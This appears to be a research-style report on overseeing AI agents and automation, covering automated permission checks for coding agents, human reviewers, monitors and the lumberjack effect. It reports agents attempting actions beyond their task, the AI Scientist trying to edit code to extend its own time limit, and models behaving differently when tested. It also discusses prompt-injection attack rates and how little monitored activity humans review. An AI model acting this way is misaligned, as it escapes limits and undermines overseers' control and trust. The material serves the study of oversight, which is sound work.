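Anthropic also compared the two modes in customers' own work. In May and June 2026, it took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data, and had an AI model grade each one on how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The threshold for serious harm was deleting rows from a company's live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity.

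These percentages are harder to draw conclusions from than the experiment, because they apply only to flagged sessions and the total harm depends on how many sessions of each kind the safety systems flagged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the systems flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 automatic ones. Then 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions would be 63 harmful sessions and 2.4% of the flagged automatic ones would be 72, so the automatic mode would have more harmful sessions despite its lower percentage. If the systems flagged both kinds at the same rate, the automatic mode would be much safer.

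The automatic mode was also still optional at the time, so users chose their own mode. People who work on live systems, where an agent can delete a database, might have preferred to approve actions themselves. The figures are consistent with the experiment, but they can't show by themselves that the check prevented the harm.

In March, Anthropic had been more guarded. It tested the earlier version on 52 overreaching actions that agents had attempted inside the company, and the check missed nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%. The company wrote that for someone who carefully approves every action, switching to the check is "arguably a regression". In most of the misses it examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action, a mistake an attentive user would not have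 made.

The check has improved since then. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it by placing hostile actions in records of real coding work. After Anthropic made changes, the share of these actions that the check missed fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were built to be hard to catch, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in everyday use. Anthropic still tells users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

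### How far automatic approval has spread

Automatic approval went from a trial to the normal way of starting Claude Code in less than eight months. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the company introduced the check on 24 March as a research preview for its Team plan and opened it to all users on 10 July. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, while large companies and people who paid through cloud providers still had to choose it. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Sessions launched from scripts, agents built with Anthropic's development kit, and a configuration for American health data still start in manual mode.

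In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps on those three plans, so the change now affects people who don't write software. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, users can go back to approving actions in the middle of a session.

OpenAI has been slower to make automatic approval a default. *Running Codex safely* describes it as an opt-in feature. But Trębacz and colleagues report that it accounted for most use of the Codex desktop app inside OpenAI by the end of April. OpenAI still requires users to approve any other app on their computer before Codex operates it.

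### When the check hands control back

Those who think the human matters more as automation advances have a good reply: even with an automated check, the user sometimes has to take over. When the check blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. But after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. The user then has to judge a situation that neither the agent nor the check could resolve, in work they have not been following and probably want finished.

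Yan's experiment included a group in this position. An AI model had reviewed the 18 actions in advance, allowed eight and passed the other ten to the participant. Those ten included all seven actions that went beyond the task. Participants blocked 53.9% of those seven and approved the rest, doing slightly worse than people who judged every action without help.

If the model had blocked all ten actions instead of asking for approval, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the eleven actions the task required. Not every approval was a mistake. Most participants were happy for the assistant to phone the airport and confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do, while fewer than a third let it post publicly that they were travelling. Although no real money or data was at stake, the experiment shows how a person can undo much of the benefit of a nearly perfect check.

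False alarms could make this worse. Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 actions are dangerous, and that a check has the catch rate from the August study and the false-alarm rate from March. It would block about 9 dangerous actions and about 40 harmless ones. If the user had to review every blocked action, approving would be right four times out of five, and the user would soon go back to approving out of habit. Several blocks in a row are probably a better sign of trouble than a single one, which is a reason to wait before calling the user.

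Defenders of the check can answer that people now have far fewer decisions to make. In an example Trębacz and colleagues give from OpenAI's own use, 720 of 10,000 actions would have needed the user's approval under the manual system. The check approved 713 of these and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Someone who gets three questions instead of 720 can spend more time on each, although nobody has shown that they do.

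Another option is to stop the work without calling anyone. When Anthropic's check runs with no user present, the session ends after repeated blocks. That works for many coding jobs, because the unfinished work can wait, but it is less safe for an agent that is halfway through moving a database.

### Who checks the checker

A check can also fail by allowing an action it should have blocked. Nothing flags the mistake, because the action goes ahead just like the harmless ones around it. Someone has to look for it, and few users do. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of developers said they logged or audited what their agents did.

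AI companies face the same problem on a much larger scale with the agents they use for their own research. AI monitors check records of the agents' work and flag anything suspicious for people to read. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) estimate from company disclosures that people review less than 0.01% of this activity. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and its staff read around 50 of them. If an incident produced 5,000 flags that needed human review, staff working at that rate would take nearly two years to review them, though a company would presumably find more reviewers in an emergency.

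Pistillo and colleagues also describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Supporters of automated checks could fairly argue that the monitor worked and the delay came from the people.

Adding a second AI model to watch the first helps less if both make the same mistakes. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, warns about this when AI agents are used for safety research, because models that share data, training and internal parameters may also share errors. People's mistakes can overlap with the machine's too. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers caught almost nothing that the check had missed.

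To test a checker without watching everything it does, you can plant failures and count how many it catches. US airport security tests its staff this way by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray screens. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends the same for people who approve the actions of AI agents. Apollo has run such tests on Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated checks. According to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has published such a test of the human reviewers who handle the flags inside these companies. They add that planted tests probably make detection look better than it is, since people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

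These tests let people oversee a check without approving individual actions. Someone still has to decide what counts as a failure, plant realistic examples and repeat the tests whenever the check or the agent changes. This work needs expertise, but it doesn't require anyone to stay alert through thousands of harmless requests.

### Moving people to larger decisions

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Plans come up less often, describe in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and arrive before the user has lost track of the work. The difference suggests that people still judge what agents do, and that their attention would be better spent on decisions as large as whether to approve a plan.

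However, users may reject a plan because they wanted a different feature or changed their mind, so a rejection doesn't necessarily prevent an accident. Agents also produce plans that need revision more often than they ask to run a dangerous command, so some of the gap would exist even if users paid equal attention to both. Nobody has planted a dangerous step in a plan and counted how many people noticed, as Anthropic did with permission prompts.

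The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues already seem to use their attention in roughly this way. Their most common reason for interrupting an agent was that it had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%). About a third said they had stepped in because of a risky or destructive command. 65% said an agent should check in with them about changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% said it should do so when instructions are unclear. This suggests a sensible division of labour. The automated check can look for destructive commands, which it does more reliably than a tired person, while the user clarifies instructions and decides on changes where a mistake would be serious.

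Getting people to decide earlier is not enough by itself, as Yan's third group showed. These participants set a rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, before the simulated day began. They could tell the assistant to go ahead, ask, or never do it. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. When the requests came, they approved two thirds of the overreach they saw, and the group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who had judged every action from the start. Yan's data don't explain why this group was so permissive.

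### Whether alignment will end the need for oversight

Some people make the stronger claim that oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems are well aligned, meaning that they reliably pursue the goals people intend. The best argument for this is that an employer doesn't approve everything a capable, honest employee does, and an agent with the same qualities would deserve the same freedom. Trębacz and colleagues say that OpenAI should aim for a future in which agents can have the same permissions as employees, but that this future has not arrived. The essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* goes further and proposes that developers first build agents comparable to the most trustworthy and competent people alive, then direct those agents to solve the remaining problems of aligning much more capable AI.

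Some evidence suggests that better behaviour by the agent can provide most of the protection. Anthropic commissioned a test of attacks that hide malicious instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page. None of 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models with the automated check running, but only 0.09% succeeded without any check, so there was very little left for the check to prevent. By contrast, OpenAI's own automatic review reduced successful attacks on its GPT-5.6 Sol from about 19% to 6%.

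A different argument, made in a comment on *Human-AI Complementarity*, is that if an AI could accurately predict what a committee would say about a proposal, it could act on the prediction without the committee meeting. *Human-AI Complementarity*, by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, argues instead that people must stay involved to judge whether the principles an AI follows are reasonable. The prediction argument also assumes that somebody has checked the AI's predictions against real committees' decisions. That would be hardest for new and unusual proposals, where there are few past decisions to compare with and a mistake may matter most.

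Mitchell and colleagues reply that the claim relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. They also doubt that a perfect agent is possible or even desirable, because an agent flexible enough to serve many people will meet users with conflicting needs and will therefore sometimes fail. More specifically, they object that alignment training can set off the feedback loop described earlier, because it partly rewards answers people prefer, and people tend to prefer fluent, confident answers even when these make them less sceptical. Developers increasingly replace human ratings with AI feedback, which Mitchell and colleagues think further weakens human correction.

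They also point out that regulations require human oversight today, which is true but irrelevant to whether people will need it later. The objection about training is stronger, although it applies to a particular training method and would be weaker if developers found one that depended less on what people like.

A more basic difficulty is knowing when an AI has become trustworthy enough. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish models in normal use from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. While this is the case, good results on those tests can't justify removing oversight. Some specialists have still become more hopeful. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research says that basic methods for overseeing more capable AI have worked better than he expected. Another researcher,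 Dalrymple, finds current models more aligned than he expected, but still puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 5% or more.

The comparison with employees does not fully support the stronger claim. Banks trust their senior staff but still require a second signature on large transfers, and companies with honest accountants still pay for audits. An AI that earned the same trust could reasonably work without permission prompts, but its employer would have the same reasons to audit it and to reserve some decisions for someone else.

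## The view that people can oversee well if their work is redesigned

Some researchers think a company that reserves some decisions for people can arrange the work so that they make those decisions well. In their view, overseers fail because they face a stream of similar requests, see little of what the machine has done, get no practice at the task and gain nothing by stopping the machine. They expect that the same people would catch more mistakes if employers and developers changed these conditions, without anyone having to give up automation.

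The experiment by Hossain and colleagues gives this view some support, since volunteers stopped more malicious requests when the screen also showed what had led up to them. A comparison of older studies points the same way. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four that did not, experts did tasks that fitted their own work, and the bias was much weaker in other studies that met those conditions. Several of the rest hired online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Perhaps those workers accepted bad advice because they had no reason to check it. The studies also differed in how hard the tasks were, so motivation may be only part of the explanation.

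### Bainbridge's remedies

People usually cite Bainbridge's 1983 paper for the problem it describes, but it also proposes solutions. The problem is a paradox in which automation stops operators from actively running the process but leaves them a job that only someone actively running it could do. Most of the solutions either restore some of that involvement or make operators less dependent on it.

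Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail obviously. People under strain tend to get gradually worse instead of stopping altogether, and engineers had listed this as an advantage humans have over machines. She advised against designing machines to do the same, because a gradual decline is hard to notice. She also wanted automatic controls to check for unusual movements in the process they were correcting. On the Boeing 747 that lost an engine, a warning that the autopilot's correction was growing might have alerted the crew before the autopilot disengaged.

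AI agents can hide failures by trying to change the limits they were supposed to work within. Passi and Singh describe tests of the AI Scientist, a system that the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. When its experiments ran past a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments faster. The failure would have been obvious if the system had stopped and reported that it had run out of time.

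Bainbridge thought that if a person has to check a computer's individual decisions, the computer should make them using methods and at a pace the person can follow, even if another method is technically more efficient. Otherwise, a person who disagrees with a decision can't trace the steps behind it to see where the disagreement starts.

Passi and Singh saw a scientist make this trade in the fruit-fly laboratory. An agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. A trained classifier could have used more information, including the fly's posture, but the lead researcher could draw a simple speed threshold as a line on a graph and see whether the labels made sense. He also plotted the positions of the left and right legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. If they didn't, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But the graphs could still look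 right when every label was off by one video frame, which could happen when the agent moved data between a programming language that counts from zero and one that counts from one.

To keep operators in practice, Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice if managers rejected that idea. A crude simulator can teach how a plant generally behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to cover general strategies for solving problems. For example, trainers could simulate rare faults that the trainees did not know about. She thought it ironic to teach operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence.

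Bainbridge also described measures that did not work. Plants often made operators write down readings at intervals to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Permission prompts have the same weakness, because a click does not show that the person considered the request. She cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

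### Measures for AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues have compiled a list of ways to support people who oversee AI agents, several of which resemble Bainbridge's suggestions. Developers decide whether to adopt the ones that change what the user sees and when, and employers decide on those that change the working day.

One measure is to have users record their own judgement before they see the agent's. A developer who wants an agent to fix the shop's order page could first note that the job should involve one database query and one page. If the agent's plan also changes the payment code, the developer will probably notice the mismatch. Without the note, they might find the plan reasonable, since people are more likely to agree with a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view. Somebody can also audit the note later.

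Reviewing whole units of work is meant to keep users from seeing an agent's actions only in fragments. The agent completes a logical piece of work, such as the entire date fix, and then shows all the changes together. This suits work that the user can undo. For consequential steps, such as paying an invoice, Mitchell and colleagues propose gating, in which the agent stops until the user explicitly verifies the step. The agent may offer several options instead of one to accept or reject, and it could also ask a question, such as what assumption the approval rests on. These measures work best together, because a user who doesn't have to approve every file edit has more attention left for the payment.

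Employers can also use planted errors to check whether an overseer is still paying attention. Someone who misses them might need a break, a different task or more training. Bainbridge warned against a cruder version of this idea, making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. To avoid that, an employer would have to tell overseers that some errors are deliberate, and make sure that any they miss never take effect.

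Breaks and rotation are based on the assumption that attention runs out however conscientious a person is. An employer can enforce pauses, divide a long task among several people, or move staff between supervising the AI and doing the work themselves. But handovers take time. Bainbridge's manual operators arrived 15 minutes early. If overseers did the same and changed every half hour, the company would be paying two people for half the time.

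Regular practice without AI is meant to ensure that somebody in the organisation still understands the work well enough to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues also want to separate the reviewer from anyone who gains by approval. A sales manager whose bonus depends on the number of offers sent out is badly placed to decide whether an AI-written offer is misleading. Employers can also reduce the pressure to approve by dropping output targets that penalise careful review. None of this helps a person using an agent alone, because they want the task finished and are also the agent's only overseer.

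Mitchell and colleagues support the inventory with research on other kinds of automation but do not test it on people overseeing agents. Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026), in *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, went further by building a system that turns medical information into simple medication instructions for patients, including people with cognitive disabilities. If automated checks find that a dose contradicts the patient's medication data, or that a safety warning is missing, a human reviewer must look at the text before the patient gets it. Jerry and colleagues report no user study, so it is unclear whether reviewers would handle these texts well.

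### Making people think before they see the answer

One measure researchers have tested is asking people to record their own judgement first. This is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick, habitual response at the moment of decision. The idea comes partly from medicine, where doctors use checklists and pauses to avoid settling on a diagnosis too soon.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, analysed results from 199 online workers who looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with one that had fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. Most had help from a simulated AI, which misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. In some conditions, people saw the AI's advice and an explanation straight away. In others, they either made a decision before seeing the advice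 and could then revise it, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or clicked a button to see it. In another condition, people worked without AI.

These are the results for finding the right ingredient:

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

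When the AI was wrong, the forcing steps more than tripled the share of correct answers, but people who never saw the advice still did much better. The steps recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing bad advice. The three kinds of step did not clearly differ in effect, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than simply waiting.

The overall score rose by only one point, although a gain of 19 points on a quarter of the meals should have raised it by nearly five. People may therefore have done slightly worse when the AI was right, but the difference is small enough to be chance. If thinking harder does make people worse in those cases, the effect matters more as AI improves. With an AI that is wrong once in a hundred times, a forcing step before every decision could lower overall accuracy. The step would still be worthwhile where a missed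 error does far more damage than a false alarm.

The benefit also varied between people. When the AI was wrong, only people who enjoy effortful thinking clearly improved on the complete task, which included choosing the replacement, and their accuracy rose only from 2% to 11%. On the easier task of finding the ingredient, people gained about equally whether or not they enjoy effortful thinking.

Later results have been mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing measures failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was most marked among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues tried a related measure on 192 people answering difficult questions with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Half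 of them first had to read the AI's arguments for both possible answers. They did better on questions the AI had got wrong, but no better overall.

The study closest to overseeing an agent is *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan before giving a final judgement. Another considered how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

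People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed plans, and those who considered what-if questions accepted the most. Only these two groups clearly differed from each other in how often they accepted flawed plans, and no group differed clearly from the people who got no exercise. Ghosh and colleagues recommend the assumptions exercise for reviewing plans, but their comparisons are better evidence that it beats the what-if exercise than that it beats no exercise.

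One likely reason these measures are unreliable is that they make people stop without making mistakes easier to find. According to *AI Watchdog*, a set of five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task oneself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI and were less likely to correct a wrong label if the correction took extra work. So an interface that requires a written reason to reject an agent's work, but only a single click to approve it, encourages approval.

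### Oversight as a job

Participants in these experiments usually spend an hour or less on the task. An employee may oversee the same system for years, and so has more time to become bored or to doubt that the work matters. Bainbridge cited early research by Ekkers and colleagues in which operators felt a greater sense of achievement when they had a controllable process, a good interface and varied activities. She thought this also mattered for safety, because high stress leads to errors.

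In the co-design workshops that Faas and colleagues described in 2025, twelve people with experience of marking students' work tried overseeing an AI that marked answers for them. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's, much like the operators in Ephrath's study. They found this slow and frustrating. One participant knew the job was to oversee the AI, but said the layout of the answers brought back old marking habits.

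The participants then designed interfaces that would discourage this. Two of the four groups left out the buttons for accepting or rejecting each answer. Others wanted to sort the answers to start where the AI was least confident, or where a student was about to fail. Where people start affects which mistakes they find. One participant looked for students whom the AI had marked too harshly and found the work worthwhile, while another looked for undeserved full marks and felt bad about taking points away. Overseers who follow such feelings may correct marks that are too low and leave those that are too high.

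The workshops led to twelve design considerations, such as giving overseers varied work and showing them the effect of their corrections, but did not test them. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) later tried some of these considerations in a real job. For three months, they followed eight tutors on a university statistics course who reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors had to comment on at least five conversations a week.

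After about two months, the researchers made six changes. Tutors could now filter the conversations, save some for later, share them with colleagues, read comments on their own feedback and send messages to students. The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions once to reflect what the tutors had written, for instance by telling it to reveal less of the solution in its hints. The tutors worked with the new version for about three weeks.

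The tutors particularly liked choosing which conversations to read and sharing odd ones with each other. All but one rated their sense of mastering the job higher. But the work was still repetitive, and they still couldn't tell whether most of their comments had any effect. One tutor had complained earlier that the job was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". The study had eight people and no comparison group, so the ratings cannot show that the new features caused the improvement. It also measured how tutors experienced the work, not how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught.

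The tutors also contradicted each other, and sometimes themselves, because nobody had decided how the assistant should behave. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can show such disagreements but can't resolve them, so someone at the university has to choose a standard.

### Who has to provide the conditions

This need for somebody to set a standard fits the organisational version of the view. In their July 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that users cannot provide the conditions for oversight by themselves. They depend mostly on developers and employers for knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention. Developers have concentrated on intervention, although a pause button is of little use to users who can't tell when to press it. They have done so partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than an understandable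 account of what an agent has done.

Passi and Singh want developers to let users click on part of a result to see the steps that produced it. The amount of detail shown should depend on the person and the task. An expert doing something risky may need a record of every action, while a beginner may do better with a short summary and automatic warnings.

Employers have to provide time, training and authority. Passi and Singh want them to specify who can stop an agent, cancel its access to other systems or make it repeat the work. They should also make access to the agent's records a condition of using it, so that investigators do not have to rely on the supplier's goodwill. Incidents worth reporting would include results that an agent reached by an unsound method, like the analysis that used one fly to represent the whole group.

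If employers assign oversight without these resources, the overseer may become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the overseer absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. Suppose a clerk has to confirm 500 payments a day that an AI has prepared, and one turns out to be fraudulent. The record shows that the clerk approved it, but may not show that they had less than a minute for each payment and no access to the evidence the AI had used.

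Laws can create this position too. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green criticised policies that allow governments to use algorithms on condition that a person reviews the results. He argued that people are often unable to do what these policies expect of them, so the requirement can make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable without making it safer. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt it.

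This criticism is compatible with redesigning the work, but it puts the burden of proof on the agency. The agency would have to test whether its staff catch the actual system's mistakes, rather than simply promise that they will be careful. If they failed, it would have to improve the arrangement or do without the algorithm.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education and law enforcement. Under Article 14, these systems must be designed, including with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

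The article's fourth paragraph, reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, requires the system to enable its overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance, and remain aware of automation bias. The system must also, to the same extent, let them interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and intervene in its operation.

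A stricter rule covers systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. *Article 14* allows exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the rule is disproportionate under EU or national law.

These provisions cover much of what Passi and Singh ask for, but they put most of the burden on the system's supplier. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that this focus on the supplier does not adequately address how design and context contribute to the bias. It also notes that a duty to raise awareness is hard to enforce. A supplier might meet that duty with a page of training material, while the customer gives its staff a few seconds for each decision.

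Companies do not yet have to comply with the requirements for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review, and postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for stand-alone systems, such as software for ranking job applicants, as 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by safety legislation, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. An agent that edits a shop's order page would not normally belong to either group.

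### What redesign costs

Friction takes time. Adding the 30-second pause from the meal experiment before each of the 720 manual approvals in OpenAI's example from the previous section would take six hours. The automated check left only three questions, and pausing before each of those would take a minute and a half. Careful human review is therefore much more practical if software has already dealt with the routine cases. Mitchell and colleagues accept this, and include automated checks in their inventory for anything that does not require judgement.

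Users may also dislike being made to think. Buçinca and colleagues found that people rated designs with forcing steps as more complex, but on average did not like or trust either kind of design significantly more than the other. People who liked or trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. In the study of AI plans, participants found the what-if exercise more helpful, although the group that used it accepted flawed plans most often.

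User satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether oversight works, but companies that sell agents have good reason to pay attention to it. Customers can choose a competitor's product or turn off safeguards that slow them down, as many Claude Code users did with permission prompts. An employer can require safeguards that its staff would not choose, but a person using an agent at home will probably keep only the ones they find worthwhile.

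Measuring how well people oversee raises a different objection. Software can record how long a reviewer spends on each item, how often they disagree with the agent and whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge performance. They also expect people to adapt to whatever their employer measures. For example, a reviewer required to spend two minutes on each item can leave the screen open and look away, and one expected to disagree sometimes can reject a few harmless actions.

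Planted errors are harder to game, because the reviewer has to find something. People may still learn to recognise them, and a single reviewer's score is unreliable if the errors are rare. Suppose each reviewer in a team gets ten planted errors a month. A reviewer who catches five could have a true catch rate between about 24% and 76%. If 20 reviewers catch 100 out of 200, the range for the team narrows to between 43% and 57%. A company can therefore find out whether its oversight works without keeping individual scores, and it would have little basis for rewarding or punishing anyone on a month's results.

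## Do people cope worse with failures as automation increases?

Psychologists have long tested arguments like Bainbridge's by giving people an automatic aid designed to work for a while and then fail. They compare people whose aid did a little of the task with people whose aid did nearly all of it. They usually predict that a higher degree of automation will improve routine performance but worsen performance when the automation fails. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

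*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes an experiment on a simulated robotic arm of the kind astronauts use. Participants steered the arm by hand, steered it with the help of an orange line that marked the path, or supervised an autopilot that followed the line. After several hours of training and six trials without a fault, the seventh trial used wrong coordinates, which sent the arm towards a table, and the warning of nearby hazards also failed. People with the autopilot had been the fastest and most accurate until then, but they did worst on the seventh trial. The orange line had brought some of the autopilot's benefit on the earlier trials, with very little loss of performance on the seventh.

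### Eighteen experiments pooled

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested the prediction more broadly in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation.

The ranking was based on the four functions described earlier (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out). Doing the task by hand ranked lowest, and a system ranked higher if it did more of one function or also took on a later one. In a hospital, for example, software that recommends a treatment ranks above software that only diagnoses, and a pump that gives the drug by itself ranks higher still.

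Few of the original papers reported how large their effects were, so the researchers ranked the results as well, and treated two conditions as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant. They then calculated a rank correlation for each experiment. It is +1 if the measure always rises with the degree of automation, −1 if it always falls, and near 0 if there is no consistent direction. These are the averages:

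| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, but the evidence that automation improves routine work is much stronger than the evidence for the other three effects. Of the nine experiments that measured performance after a breakdown, five found that it got worse with more automation, three found no clear direction and one found the opposite. The average effect was statistically significant (p = 0.03), and the average for situation awareness was barely significant (p = 0.049). Both tests were one-tailed, so they could detect an effect only in the predicted direction. Ordinary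 two-tailed tests would give about 0.06 and 0.10. The result for workload narrowly missed significance even on the one-tailed test.

The correlations also measure how consistently performance fell, not how far it fell. Someone who reacts slightly late and someone who loses control completely both count as doing worse. The meta-analysis therefore can't provide the share of failures caught that the earlier worked example uses, or show whether the harm from worse takeovers outweighs the benefit of having fewer of them.

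The researchers found the sharpest drop where automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. They suggest that people remember a situation better when they have had to decide what to do about it. Across six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. That figure deserves little weight because only two of the six measured such performance, and members of the same Berlin group ran both. The explanation is still plausible, and the robotic arm results fit it.

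The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, accept that the lack of real operators in complex settings was an obvious drawback. Students who have just learned a task don't have years of experience to fall back on when the aid fails. They also have less skill and less familiarity with the plant to lose.

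### The nuclear simulator

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) describes an experiment with eight licensed crews of three in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole nuclear plant rather than a single task. The crews followed operating procedures using four versions of a computerised system, ranging from one that left every step to the operators to one that carried out much of the procedure itself.

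Each session began with a routine test of the valves that relieve pressure in the reactor, during which one valve stuck open. The crew could deal with this by closing another valve in the same line. They had to do so again when a later disturbance, and then an automatic reactor shutdown, brought the faulty valve back into use. If the lumberjack effect held, crews with more automation should have responded more slowly or less well. Jamieson and Skraaning found no such difference and no effect on workload, while situation awareness increased with automation.

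*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, an earlier set of slides by Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), reports a similar experiment at a French simulator. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no measurable effect on how people handled failures. This is weaker evidence, because most of the participants were engineers, not licensed operators, and they worked alone and were free to ignore the system. Jamieson and Skraaning also point out that one of the more realistic experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis had found no effect on performance after a breakdown. The 20 air traffic controllers in that experiment did somewhat worse with an unreliable aid than with none, but the difference could have been chance.

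### What the two sides dispute

Wickens and colleagues raised five objections to the nuclear study. The simplest is that eight crews are too few, because crews differ a great deal and a small study can easily miss a real effect. Jamieson and Skraaning defended their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They added two scenarios from the same series of experiments, which they calculated gave the analysis a 94% chance of detecting an effect. It still found none in response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). A large effect is therefore unlikely in these crews, but the analysis could have missed a small one.

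The objection to the measure of situation awareness is harder to answer. After each scenario, operators rated how important various readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the stuck valve came up throughout the scenario, so operators had to keep its significance in mind as they worked. They also say nobody has a fully validated measure for this kind of plant. Even so, ratings made at the end cannot show what an operator understood in the first minute of the fault, when a takeover most depends on that understanding. The reported rise in awareness is therefore weak evidence against the lumberjack effect.

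The operators' ratings did fit the effect. With more automation, they reported more trouble staying in the loop and poorer cooperation with the system. Wickens and colleagues think Jamieson and Skraaning dismissed these ratings too quickly. The ratings might reflect unfamiliarity with new software, as Jamieson and Skraaning suggest, but could also be an early sign of a problem that the crews were skilled enough to work around. The study can't distinguish these explanations. It also didn't measure routine performance, so it tested only the failure half of the trade-off.

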